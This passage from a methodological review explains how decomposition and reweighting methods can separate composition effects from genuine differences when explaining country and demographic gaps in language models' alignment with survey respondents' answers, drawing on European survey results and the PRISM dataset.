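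| Baseline | Education | Intercepts | Unexplained component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-graduates | −0.012 | +0.040 | 0.028 |
| Graduates | +0.008 | +0.020 | 0.028 |
| Average of the two (Yun) | −0.002 | +0.030 | 0.028 |
| Weighted by each country's own mix | −0.048 | +0.076 | 0.028 |

Yun rejects the weighted version because it forces each variable's explained and unexplained contributions to cancel out. Here education contributes +0.048 to the explained component and −0.048 to the unexplained one, so it appears to contribute nothing overall.

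But the simple average is arbitrary too. It gives each category equal weight, so its figure of 0.030 for the intercepts is the gap A and B would have if half the people in each country were graduates. It also depends on how finely the survey divides people. If we split non-graduates into two categories with identical scores, education's contribution moves from −0.002 to −0.005, although nobody's answers have changed. Popli reports that economists have not agreed on a normalisation and advises choosing a baseline that makes sense in context.

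*A new outlook on identification in detailed wage decompositions* argues that the problem comes from misinterpreting the dummy variables' contributions, and that Gardeazabal and Ugidos's solution has important drawbacks. This diagnosis fits A and B well. The figures −0.012 and +0.008 both correctly reflect how the gap differs from the one in the baseline category, but neither is education's share of the unexplained gap. Publishing the gaps themselves, 0.02 among graduates and 0.04 among non-graduates, is simpler because they need no baseline.

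### Two variables that go together

The explained component is also hard to divide among demographic variables because they are correlated. In the four-category version of B, 60% of graduates are secular, compared with 20% of non-graduates. If we compare the two countries by education alone, we therefore attribute to education some of the difference associated with religiosity.

Many researchers add variables one at a time and credit each with however much the unexplained gap shrinks. With B's scores, education alone explains 0.048 of the gap between A and B, and adding religiosity explains the remaining 0.028. If we start with religiosity, it explains 0.055 and education adds only 0.021. Education's share of the gap is 63% when it is added first and 27% when it is added second, even though the people and the final regression are the same.

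Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, criticises this practice and proposes starting from the full regression instead. Let $\gamma$ be the coefficient on a country indicator in a regression on both countries' respondents together. Adding demographic variables to the regression changes $\gamma$ by exactly

$$\gamma^{\text{base}} - \gamma^{\text{full}} = \sum_k \Gamma_k\,\beta_k,$$

where $\beta_k$ is variable $k$'s coefficient in the full regression and $\Gamma_k$ is the difference between the two countries in the average of that variable. Each variable gets its own term, and no order is involved. For A and B the terms are 0.032 for education and 0.044 for religiosity, the same as in the detailed decomposition.

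Shapley values, which the previous section used to average over two reference groups, can also average over the orders in which variables enter. Let $v(s)$ be the part of the gap that a set of variables $s$ explains. With $m$ variables, variable $j$ receives

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s\,\not\ni\, j} \binom{m-1}{|s|}^{-1}\left[v(s \cup j) - v(s)\right],$$

which is its average contribution when it joins the others in a random order. The results are as follows:

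| Method | Education | Religiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Education enters first | 0.048 | 0.028 |
| Religiosity enters first | 0.021 | 0.055 |
| Gelbach | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| Shapley | 0.034 | 0.042 |

The last two rows are close here, but the methods behave differently. Shapley values give some credit to a variable with a coefficient of zero in the full regression if it is correlated with one that matters. They also depend on how many questions the survey asks about a topic. If the survey recorded religiosity in two identical variables, education's Shapley value would fall from 0.034 to 0.030 and religion's combined value would rise to 0.046. Gelbach's method is less sensitive to this because near-duplicates split the credit that a single variable would get. But it gives education no credit for any effect that works through religiosity.

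How much of the gap to attribute to education depends on how education and religion are causally related. If going to university makes people less religious, and nothing else connects the two, then giving B as many graduates as A would also make B more secular. Its mean would rise by 0.048, the figure we get by entering education first. If secular people are simply more likely to go to university, the extra degrees would not change anyone's religion, and the mean would rise by 0.032. Averaging over orders combines figures that rest on different causal assumptions, only one of which may be true, and we can't determine which from the scores and shares.

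### Variables that are not in the data

Omitting a variable can inflate both another variable's share and the unexplained component. In the same example, suppose the survey had no question on religiosity. B's graduates score 0.12 higher than its non-graduates. Of that, 0.08 is associated with the degree itself, and the other 0.04 arises because secular people, who score 0.10 higher, are 40 percentage points more common among graduates. A researcher with data only on education would attribute 0.048 of the gap between the groups to education, although 0.016 of that belongs to religiosity. The remaining 0.028 of religiosity's contribution would end up in the unexplained component.

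The total split is more robust than the shares. Popli explains that the unexplained component of a gap can be right even when education is related to something unrecorded, as long as that relationship is the same in both groups. Suppose that graduates are more curious than non-graduates, that curious people agree with the model more, and that people with the same education are equally curious in A and B. Comparing A's graduates with B's graduates is then fair, as is comparing their non-graduates. But the 0.048 would combine the contributions of education and curiosity, so it would be wrong to attribute it to education alone.

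Neumark's pooled regression omits country, which shifts some of the unexplained difference into the explained part, as Giesecke and Jann point out in *Decomposition methods*. With equal samples from A and B, this regression attributes 0.049 to education, more than the 0.048 obtained with B's coefficients or the 0.040 with A's. The error adds most to the contributions of the variables that differ most between the countries.

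A researcher can ask how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn a result. If an unrecorded trait raised the score by 0.20, it would have to be 60 percentage points more common among B's graduates than among its non-graduates to account for the graduates' whole lead. Such a difference would be surprisingly large, so a modest omitted trait is unlikely to remove education's share entirely. However, Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2025) note that the many formal versions of this exercise rest on different assumptions, none of which the data can refute. The data therefore can't show which version is most appropriate, and two versions may lead to different conclusions about whether a finding is robust.

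### How flexible models can misattribute a gap

The analysis so far has assumed an additive relationship between demographics and alignment. A researcher who replaces linear regression with a more flexible model needs a way to split its predictions into a part for each variable. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) showed that two popular techniques for doing this can go wrong.

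If people with the same characteristics have the same expected outcome in both populations, the whole gap is a composition effect, and a method should not attribute any of it to differences in how a variable relates to the outcome. Functional ANOVA fails this test. It splits a model's prediction into a constant, a part for each variable, and parts for combinations of variables. The error arises because it shifts each variable's or combination's part to average zero in the population under study.

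To see how, suppose that graduates score 0.70 and non-graduates 0.58 in both A and B, with 60% and 20% graduates. The calculation runs as follows:

1. In A, the constant is the country's mean, 0.652. The education part is +0.048 for graduates and −0.072 for non-graduates.
2. In B, the constant is 0.604. The education part is +0.096 for graduates and −0.024 for non-graduates.
3. To measure the difference in relationships, the researcher averages both education parts over B's people. The average of A's part is 0.2 × 0.048 − 0.8 × 0.072 = −0.048, and the average of B's part is zero.
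4. Education therefore receives −0.048 for a difference in relationships that does not exist, and the constant receives +0.048.

The two errors cancel out, so the total unexplained component is still zero, as it should be. But a researcher who looked at the individual contributions would conclude that education is related to alignment differently in the two countries and that some other feature of A raises its scores. The share-weighted normalisation would give the same figures, because both methods measure education's effects from each country's own average.

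The other technique, accumulated local effects, measures how the prediction changes as one variable changes, averaged over the other variables. In Quintero and colleagues' example, the outcome is the product of two variables in both populations, so the slope for one variable is the average value of the other. That average differs between the populations, so the estimated slopes differ even though the underlying rule is the same.

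Quintero and colleagues prove that functional ANOVA avoids this error for every possible relationship only if the two populations have the same mix, in which case there is no composition effect to separate. For categorical variables, they also prove that, under some technical conditions, a technique can rule out this error only if its breakdown ignores the population mix. An older form of functional ANOVA qualifies because it gives equal weight to every combination of characteristics. But this makes the results depend on predictions for combinations that few or no respondents have, where a flexible model can be badly wrong.

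This error does not affect the total explained and unexplained components, so flexible models are still useful for estimating them, but dividing those totals among variables is risky.

### How far a gap would close

Even if a researcher avoids all these problems and finds that education contributes 0.048 to the explained component, the gap would not necessarily shrink by 0.048 if group B had more graduates. IZA warns that decompositions generally have no causal interpretation, because nobody can change a person's identity group.

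In *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) ask how far the observed gap between two groups would close if an intervention gave both groups the same distribution of one variable, such as education. This avoids that objection because they don't try to estimate the effect of belonging to a group, and changing education is at least possible in principle.

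Their example is the wage gap between black and white men in the United States. They used a survey that had followed people since 1979, when they were 14 to 22 years old. By their early forties, black men's log wages were 0.41 lower on average, which means that they earned roughly a third less. The table shows the estimated effect of equalising different variables:

| What the intervention equalises | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
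|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood family circumstances | 0.41 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores, among men with the same childhood circumstances | 0.30 | 0.11 | 65% |
| Both test scores and childhood circumstances | 0.41 | 0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores alone | 0.41 | 0.14 | 66% |
| Years of education alone | 0.41 | 0.30 | 27% |

The estimate for test scores alone is the paper's main contribution. Childhood circumstances affect both test scores and wages, so the analysis has to adjust for them. But an intervention on test scores would leave the difference in childhood circumstances in place, and an ordinary adjustment would wrongly remove it. Jackson and VanderWeele start with the gap of 0.11 that remains when men have the same scores and the same childhood circumstances, then add back the part of the childhood difference that does not work through test scores. This brings the remaining gap to 0.14, but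 the standard error is 0.10, so the estimate is not very precise.

The definition of education makes an even bigger difference. Equalising test scores would remove 66% of the wage gap, but equalising years of schooling would remove only 27%. Surveys of values usually record qualifications or years of schooling, not what people learned, so the claim that education drives the gap could be true under one definition of education and false under the other.

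These estimates require that nothing unmeasured affects both test scores and wages among men of the same race, age and childhood circumstances. Jackson and VanderWeele show that an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition can answer the same question under this kind of assumption, but call causal interpretations "highly questionable" if researchers do not account for confounders. They also require that group membership not affect the confounders of a later variable. Alignment studies will often fail this condition. For example, the country people grow up in affects how religious their upbringing is, which may in turn affect both whether they go to university and what they think later. More general formulas can handle this, but only if the survey recorded how religious people's upbringing was.

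Suppose that a degree itself raises the score by only 0.05, and that the rest of the 0.12 reflects the families graduates come from. Equalising education would then close 0.020 (26%) of the gap between A and B, instead of 0.048 (63%). The calculation also assumes that tripling the number of graduates in B would leave the effect of a degree unchanged. Popli calls this kind of assumption strong and often invalid.

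Even when an intervention is clearly defined, a standard decomposition involves unstated choices about it. If young people in B are more likely to have degrees than old people, for example, the intervention could equalise education between the countries as a whole or only between people of the same age. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) calls a characteristic "allowable" if differences due to it are acceptable and the intervention should leave them alone. It points out that the usual detailed Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition treats no characteristic as allowable, while common reweighting versions treat all of them as allowable when they set the target for the intervention. The two methods can therefore give different results for education even if both estimate a causal effect correctly.

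A variable can also contribute to a gap in ways other than a difference in its average level. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) distinguishes three mechanisms. In the case of alignment, group A could score higher because more of its people have degrees, because a degree changes people's views more in A, or because the people whose views a degree would change most are more likely to get one in A than in the other group. A difference in the share of graduates captures only the first mechanism.

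### Decomposing an algorithm's performance

The closest method in machine learning comes from Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*. They wanted to explain why an algorithm that works well on one population does worse on another. Their method divides a person's characteristics into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and other variables, such as medical diagnoses. It then splits the change in performance into three terms:

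$$\Lambda = \Lambda_W + \Lambda_Z + \Lambda_Y.$$

The first term comes from differences between the groups in baseline variables, the second from differences in the other variables among people with the same baseline, and the third from differences in outcomes among people who match on all the variables. Shapley values then divide the second and third terms among individual variables.

In one test, an algorithm that predicted whether patients would soon return to hospital was right for 70% of patients in general but only 53% of those with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the mix of patients. Nearly all of the recorded characteristics differed significantly between the two groups, but two diagnoses, both related to drugs or mental health, were estimated to contribute most. In a second test, an algorithm that predicted who had public health insurance was right 84% of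 the time in Nebraska and 66% in Louisiana, mainly because similar people had different insurance in the two states. Income was the most important variable.

A researcher could adapt the method to alignment by replacing the algorithm's errors with the distance between a person's answers and the model's. The method assumes outcomes with only two values, so it would need some changes. There are also two obstacles to using it to decide between education and religion. It doesn't break down the first term by variable, so any demographic variable in the baseline would get no share of its own. For the other variables, Feng and colleagues define importance as the proportion of the variation in performance changes that a variable explains, not as its share of the average gap. If A's extra graduates raised scores among the young and lowered them among the old, education could be very important by this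 measure but contribute nothing to the gap.

The method does not require the researcher to know what causes what, which Feng and colleagues present as an advantage. Instead, it tests hypothetical shifts in which some variables influence others and checks how well each fits the observed changes. That makes it useful for identifying variables to investigate, but it does not estimate the effect of changing education.

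### Why a composition effect does not clear the model

Even if education accounts for the whole gap between two countries, and degrees do change people's answers, the gap may still reflect a bias in the model. A composition effect depends both on the share of graduates in each country and on how differently graduates and non-graduates score, and that difference in scores depends on the model's answers.

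Take a single question with five options. All graduates in both countries choose option 2 and all non-graduates choose option 4. As before, 60% of A's people and 20% of B's are graduates. The table shows the scores of three models that give different answers, using the formula that divides by the number of options:

| Model's answer | Graduates' score | Non-graduates' score | A's mean | B's mean | Gap |
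|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | +0.16 |
| Option 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Option 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.92 | −0.16 |

The within-group effect is zero for all three models, so a decomposition would attribute both non-zero gaps entirely to education. But the populations are the same in every row, so the model's answer determines whether there is a gap and which country it favours. Feng and colleagues similarly note that a large shift in a variable may hardly affect a prediction algorithm's performance if the algorithm is not sensitive to it.

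The first model agrees equally with similar people in A and B, so a developer could fairly say that it treats the two alike. This is evidence against a tilt towards A as such, but the model still agrees much more with graduates than with non-graduates in both. The European data show real tilts of this kind, such as higher scores for Protestants than for Orthodox Christians. If that gap holds within countries, a country with many Orthodox Christians will score lower than an otherwise similar Protestant one, and religious mix will account for the difference statistically even though the model still favours Protestants.

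Economists face a similar problem with wages. If discrimination discourages women from staying in work, they will have less experience, and a decomposition will count the resulting loss of pay as explained by experience. Popli warns that estimates of discrimination may also be too low because the regression coefficients already reflect how the labour market treats people.

When people disagree, a model that gives one answer will usually be closer to some of them than to others. Whether a tilt towards graduates is a fault depends on the question and on what the model is for. But the tilt is a property of the model, and a developer can change it. In the five-option example, moving the model's answer from option 2 to option 3 closes the gap without changing the number of graduates in B.

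## Reweighting countries to a common population: the European evidence

A model's tilt towards graduates can produce a gap between two countries if one has a larger share of graduates. Surveys show these shares only indirectly, because the sample mix (the share of respondents in each category) can differ from the population mix, depending on how researchers found people and who agreed to take part. An error in the sample mix looks exactly like a composition effect, so researchers need to correct it before they decompose a gap.

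### From the sample to the population

The usual correction is post-stratification. Researchers sort respondents into categories whose true shares they know from a census, then give everyone in category $k$ of country $c$ the weight

$$v_{ck} = \frac{s_{ck}}{\hat{s}_{ck}},$$

where $s_{ck}$ is the category's share of the population and $\hat{s}_{ck}$ is its share of the sample. In the earlier example where graduates were 20% of country B's people but 30% of its respondents, each graduate counts as 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 of a person and each non-graduate as 0.8/0.7 = 1.14, which brings B's mean down to the correct 0.604.

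Reweighting corrects imbalances only in the variables that researchers weight by. A sample with the right ages and genders can still contain too many religious people. Reweighting also works only if the graduates who answered score like the graduates who did not. This is doubtful for long surveys, because people who agree to an hour-long interview are probably more interested in politics than people who decline. Wightman and colleagues found that politically interested Europeans agree with language models more than others do, so even weighted national means may be slightly too high.

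Post-stratifying by many variables at once creates categories with very few respondents. Multilevel regression with post-stratification deals with this by combining each category's own mean with a regression's prediction for people of that kind. In its simplest form, the category's own mean gets the weight

$$\lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of respondents in the category, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their scores, and $\tau$ is the typical error of the regression's predictions. If $\sigma$ is 0.10 and $\tau$ is 0.02, a category of four people gets a weight of 14% and a category of 100 people gets 80%. The researcher then averages the combined estimates using census shares. This makes estimates for small groups much steadier, but it has a cost in comparisons between countries. If the regression borrows information from other countries, it pulls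 similar people's scores together across borders and can make the within-group effect look too small.

### How recruitment can create a gap

Recruitment sometimes differs between countries within a single dataset. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. They recruited only English speakers, all through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. In the United Kingdom and the United States, they matched samples of 300 people each to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific offered no such samples elsewhere, so they ran 33 separate country studies, balanced by gender where possible, and set quotas to get a similar number of participants from each region of the world.

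PRISM records how much people liked a model's replies, not how closely the model's survey answers match theirs, but the same recruitment in an alignment study could easily produce a gap between countries. Suppose 30% of people in each of two countries are graduates, and in both countries graduates score 0.70 and non-graduates 0.58. Both populations average 0.616. If the first country's sample has the right share of graduates but the second's comes from a website where 80% of users are graduates, the sample means are 0.616 and 0.676, a gap of 0.060 that comes entirely from recruitment.

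Post-stratifying by education would remove this gap. But no weighting could make up for the absence of people who speak no English, because the sample contains none of them to weight. Census matching covers only the variables used for matching, which in PRISM did not include education. Kirk and colleagues describe the whole dataset as skewed towards white, Western and educated people, and even the two matched samples differed somewhat from recent census figures.

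To test whether such sampling decisions matter, they simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew people from the British or American sample, picked the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited the wider sample. Some groups were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, and others were made up of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

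Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. In the American sample, groups of men chose worse for the population than representative groups of the same size. Groups of white people seemed to choose better for the population on average, but people who were not white did worse under those groups' choices, so a higher average can hide a loss for a minority. No model satisfied most people. The one that American participants chose most often had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among the replies they saw.

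PRISM's rankings of models also changed with participants' location. One version of Llama fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among those from Africa. These differences could reflect regional preferences or which Asians and Africans do paid studies in English. Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants for a new experiment, which added a second round of self-selection.

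### Inverse propensity weighting step by step

Post-stratification makes a sample resemble its own country. Inverse propensity weighting goes further and makes every country's sample resemble the same common population. The propensity is the probability that a person with a given set of characteristics lives in a given country. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the common population. Wightman and colleagues used all their European respondents combined.
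2. Train a model to predict each respondent's country from age, education, religion and so on. Record the probability $\hat{P}(c_p \mid x_p)$ it gives to the country $c_p$ where person $p$ actually lives, given that person's characteristics $x_p$.
3. Divide the person's survey weight $v_p$ by that probability to get a new weight $w_p$.
4. Average the alignment scores $A_p$ in each country with the new weights:

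$$w_p = \frac{v_p}{\hat{P}(c_p \mid x_p)}, \qquad \hat{\mu}_c = \frac{\sum_{p \in c} w_p A_p}{\sum_{p \in c} w_p}.$$

People who are unusual for their country but common elsewhere count for more, and people who are typical of their country count for less. For example, suppose that surveys of A and B have 1,000 respondents each, with the original shares of graduates:

| | Respondents | Probability of living in that country | Weight | Weighted number |
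|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's graduates | 600 | 600/800 = 0.75 | 1.33 | 800 |
| A's non-graduates | 400 | 400/1,200 = 0.33 | 3.00 | 1,200 |
| B's graduates | 200 | 200/800 = 0.25 | 4.00 | 800 |
| B's non-graduates | 800 | 800/1,200 = 0.67 | 1.50 | 1,200 |

Both countries now have 40% graduates. Their means become 0.660 and 0.628, and the gap shrinks from 0.076 to 0.032. The remaining gap equals the within-group effect from Kitagawa's symmetric formula, because the two samples are the same size and so their combined mix is halfway between the two countries' mixes. Weighting has no advantage over Kitagawa's method with one variable, but with 15 it avoids splitting respondents into thousands of small categories, because it needs only one probability for each respondent.

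The combined population depends on sample sizes. Wightman and colleagues left out the weights that adjust for the size of each country's population so that large countries would not dominate the results. Greece, with 2,757 respondents, therefore counts for more in the combined population than Germany, with 2,420. The combined population does not match any real population, but it works as a common standard for comparing countries.

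The method needs overlap between each country and the common population. Where overlap is poor, a few respondents get very large weights, as they can in doubly robust estimates. The weight is the inverse of the probability, so a probability of 0.002 gives a weight of 500. One remedy is clipping, which raises every probability below a threshold to that threshold. Clipping at 0.01 limits the weight to 100, before the survey weight is applied. This makes the mean steadier, but rare kinds of people then count for too little, so the country keeps part of its original mix. The other remedy is to drop people with low probabilities.

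### Ten models and 50,116 respondents

Wightman and colleagues' data cover 50,116 people aged 15 or over in 29 European countries and Israel. The 15 demographic variables are gender, generation, education, occupation, main activity, income, feelings about household income, money problems in childhood, ethnic majority status, immigration background, religious denomination, religiosity, interest in politics, type of area and time spent online. The questions are about trust, climate change, gender equality, gay and lesbian rights and personal values, among other topics.

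Two of the ten models are from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, two from DeepSeek and three from Mistral, although two of Mistral's are the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Their average scores on the questions all ten answered ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. To combine the models' results, Wightman and colleagues measured how far each group's mean was from the same model's overall mean, then averaged these differences over the ten models.

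Differences between groups were more stable than the scores themselves. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek V4's overall score was 0.608 to 0.609 when it reflected only the sampling of respondents. It widened to between 0.594 and 0.650 when it also reflected variation in the model's answers, which changed some majority answers and sometimes removed a question. The groups' distances from the overall mean, which matter more for a study of gaps, barely changed.

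The largest gap between countries was wider than the gap within any demographic variable:

| Groups compared | Difference in mean score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 |
| Protestants and people who are Muslim or Eastern Orthodox | 0.051 |
| Highest and lowest categories of feelings about household income | 0.0385 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 |
| Highest and lowest categories of immigration background | 0.0068 |

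Scores were higher among people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and lower among more religious people. Women scored higher than men for every model except Claude Opus 4.7, where the difference was very small. The youngest and oldest generations had the lowest average scores, but this pattern came from combining some models that aligned more closely with the young and others that aligned more closely with the old.

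The table makes country look somewhat more important than it is, because the distance between the highest and lowest groups grows with the number of groups. The highest and lowest of 30 random draws from a bell curve are about four standard deviations apart on average, whereas two draws are only about one standard deviation apart. Thirty countries would therefore show a wider range than two genders even if both kinds of difference were equally strong.

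The demographic gaps also have a composition problem. Most of Europe's Protestants live in the north, where scores are high, and many of its Orthodox Christians live in the Balkans, where scores are low. Part of the 0.051 gap between denominations may therefore reflect differences between countries.

### What changed after reweighting

If differences in population mix caused the gaps between countries, the countries' means should move closer together once every sample has the same mix. Wightman and colleagues measured this with the standard deviation of the 30 country means. The table shows their results with clipping at 0.01, along with the percentage changes:

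| Model | Before | After | Change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.0168 | 0.0143 | −15% | −0.0033 to −0.0008 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0205 | 0.0188 | −8% | −0.0022 to −0.0005 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0315 | 0.0294 | −7% | −0.0025 to −0.0010 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0261 | 0.0244 | −7% | −0.0023 to −0.0005 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium effort | 0.0296 | 0.0285 | −4% | −0.0017 to +0.0005 |
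| Mistral Medium 3.5, high effort | 0.0295 | 0.0284 | −4% | −0.0016 to +0.0005 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0249 | 0.0241 | −3% | −0.0012 to +0.0008 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0247 | 0.0240 | −3% | −0.0009 to +0.0010 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0234 | 0.0228 | −3% | −0.0010 to +0.0007 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.0231 | 0.0228 | −1% | −0.0006 to +0.0013 |

The spread fell for all ten models, but only by 1% to 15%, and the interval excludes zero for just four of them. Wightman and colleagues conclude that differences in these 15 variables cannot explain the differences between countries.

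The reductions look larger as variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations. The variance of the country means fell by 13% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 28% for Mistral Large. A 15% reduction in one study and a 28% reduction in another can describe the same change, so readers comparing studies should check which measure each used.

### Could composition still matter more than this?

A small change after reweighting would be informative because the countries' populations differ a great deal, which made a large composition effect possible. The propensity model ranked the correct country first out of 30 for 35% of respondents and in the top three for 60%. Its average AUC was 0.89, so given one person from a country and one from elsewhere, the model assigns the first person the higher probability of living there about 89% of the time.

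The same figure also raises a concern about overlap, because the better the characteristics predict a person's country, the fewer people in each country can be weighted to represent the rest of Europe. Missing answers may also have made the prediction easier. Income was missing for 21% of respondents and time online for 22%. If the model used missing answers as a predictor, its predictions may partly reflect where interviewers had trouble recording incomes.

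Reweighting also left the countries' mixes somewhat different. Wightman and colleagues measured this with standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of the variable. After reweighting, each country's standardised mean difference, averaged over all the variables, was below 0.15. For a denomination with 30% of the population, 0.15 is about seven percentage points, which could shift a country's mean by less than 0.004.

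However, the differences that remained between the samples after reweighting were largest for religious denomination, the variable whose groups differ most in alignment. If Bulgaria's reweighted sample still had 30 percentage points more Orthodox Christians than Sweden's and 30 points fewer Protestants, religion could account for another 0.015 of the gap between the two countries, or about a sixth of it. That would matter for this pair, but it is far too little to overturn the result.

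Israel's reweighted mean depended on how rare respondents were treated. Before reweighting, the country's mean was about 0.02 below the overall average. With clipping, it rose to almost exactly the average. When Wightman and colleagues instead dropped people with probabilities below 0.01 or 0.05, it stayed close to its original value. This is probably because Israel's sample contains few people who resemble the Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians who make up much of the common population.

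A fixed threshold also clips small samples more heavily. Israel's 906 respondents are 1.8% of the total, so someone whose profile is exactly as common in Israel as in the combined sample has a probability of about 0.018 of being in the Israeli sample. Clipping at 0.01 therefore affects Israeli respondents whose profile is less than 55% as common there as in the combined sample. In Italy, which has 2,865 respondents, the cutoff is 17%.

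Dropping everyone below 0.05 is a much weaker check than it seems. It removed 12,856 people, about a quarter of all respondents, and kept only Israelis whose profiles are nearly three times as common in Israel as in the combined sample. Their mean would be close to the original Israeli mean whether or not composition mattered, because they are the most typically Israeli respondents. For small countries, the estimates from clipping are therefore more informative than those from dropping, although less certain.

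The standard deviation of country means can miss the effects of reweighting, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose four countries are at −0.03, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.03 relative to the average, and reweighting moves them to −0.01, −0.03, +0.03 and +0.01. Every country has moved by 0.02, yet the standard deviation is still 0.022. The average size of the shifts would capture this movement. The European data showed nothing this extreme, and the countries kept roughly the same order under all three treatments of low probabilities. Israel still shows that a single country's composition effect can be large when the overall spread barely changes.

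Weighting also adds noise, which pushes country means apart and can hide a real reduction in their spread. If the true spread fell from 0.0231 to 0.0220, but uneven weights gave each reweighted mean a standard error of 0.006, the measured spread would be about $\sqrt{0.0220^2 + 0.006^2} = 0.0228$. A real fall of 5% would then look like a fall of 1%.

The published intervals show signs of this. In every row of the table, the estimated change is closer to the lower end of its interval, so resampling the respondents tended to produce smaller reductions than the original data did. If we take the middle of each interval as the average resampled result, a standard correction raises the reduction from 1% to about 4% for DeepSeek V4 and from 15% to about 18% for Mistral Large. Noise therefore seems to have hidden a small part of the composition effect.

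These checks do not overturn the main conclusion that the mix of these 15 variables accounts for a small part of the overall spread between European countries in alignment with these models. The evidence is much weaker for individual countries, especially small or religiously distinctive ones. Characteristics that the researchers did not include may also contribute to the spread, and several that they did include, such as religiosity and political interest, may mediate a country's influence.

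### The share of individual variance

Wightman and colleagues also measured how well country and demographics predict an individual's score. They used $R^2$, the share of the variance in individual scores that a set of variables predicts, and calculated it on people they had left out of the fit. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variance for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. The 15 demographic variables together explained about as much as country did, or less. Combining country and demographics gave clearly better predictions, with $R^2$ ranging from 27.8% for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

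The figure 27.8% appears here for two different quantities. For Claude Opus 4.6, it is the share of the variance that country alone explains, which fits the other results. The confidence interval for that model's overall mean implies that individual scores have a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.06, so a spread of 0.0315 between countries should account for between a quarter and two fifths of the total variance.

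Country and demographics together explain 27.8% for DeepSeek V4, reported as the lowest combined figure, but this is hard to reconcile with the results for Mistral Large. For that model, country explains 7.3% and demographics at most about the same, so together they would explain roughly 15% if their contributions added up. Combinations of characteristics could account for the gap between 15% and 27.8%, since Mistral Large is the only model for which boosted trees predicted clearly better than linear regression. But they would have to account for almost half of that 27.8%, so one of the numbers or model names may instead be wrong.

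None of these percentages is a share of an alignment gap, and country can have a high $R^2$ even when the gap comes entirely from population mix. If education and religiosity account for the whole gap between A and B, country alone still explains some of the variance in individual scores, because people in A score higher on average. But it adds nothing once we know each person's education and religiosity.

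The variance that country explains beyond demographics is more useful. For DeepSeek V4, demographics explain at most about 22% of the variance, and demographics and country together explain 27.8%, so country adds at least about six percentage points if the published figures are right. This is evidence that people with the same recorded characteristics score differently in different countries, and it doesn't depend on propensity weights. But it is a single figure for 30 countries, so it doesn't separate composition from genuine difference for any pair of them. Some of the variance can also be predicted from either country or demographics, and $R^2$ doesn't show how to divide that part between them.

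The results changed when Wightman and colleagues used only 21 questions based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each describes an imaginary person who thinks it is important, for example, to be rich or to help others, and respondents say how similar they are to that person. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country explained much less of the variance than it did with the full set of questions, both in absolute terms and relative to demographics. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country remained far more important than demographics.

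This is probably because the full set also asks about adoption by same-sex couples, European unification and penalties for unequal pay. As Wightman and colleagues suggest, answers to such questions may depend on a country's politics and media. For example, two people who care equally about fairness can disagree about whether to fine employers for unequal pay.

Evidence from outside Europe also shows that the topic matters. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) calculates how much of the variation in World Values Survey answers lies between countries. The share averaged 31% for questions about sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 13% for the economy and 9% for science and technology. An alignment study that asks many questions about sexuality will therefore tend to find larger differences between countries than one that asks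 about science, even if both use the same people and model.

### Do values vary more within countries or between them?

Psychologists were debating how much countries matter to people's values long before anyone scored language models. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three datasets, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Schwartz later summarised the finding as showing that values vary much more within countries than between them. In *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture*, he proposed that culture lies in the values behind a society's institutions rather than in beliefs its members share.

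In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defended the nation as a unit of study. They averaged individuals' answers within towns and regions and found that nations accounted for most of the variation between these averages. Religious, linguistic and demographic groups added very little.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. If country accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variance between individuals, its share of the variance between averages of $n$ randomly chosen compatriots is

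$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}.$$

With $\rho$ at 20% and groups of 50 people, this is 93%. Country can therefore predict an individual's values poorly and still account for nearly all the variation between group averages in the same data. Real towns are not random groups of people from the same country, so the true figure would be lower, but the arithmetic works the same way. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, likewise treat the study of societies and the study of individual minds as separate traditions with different goals.

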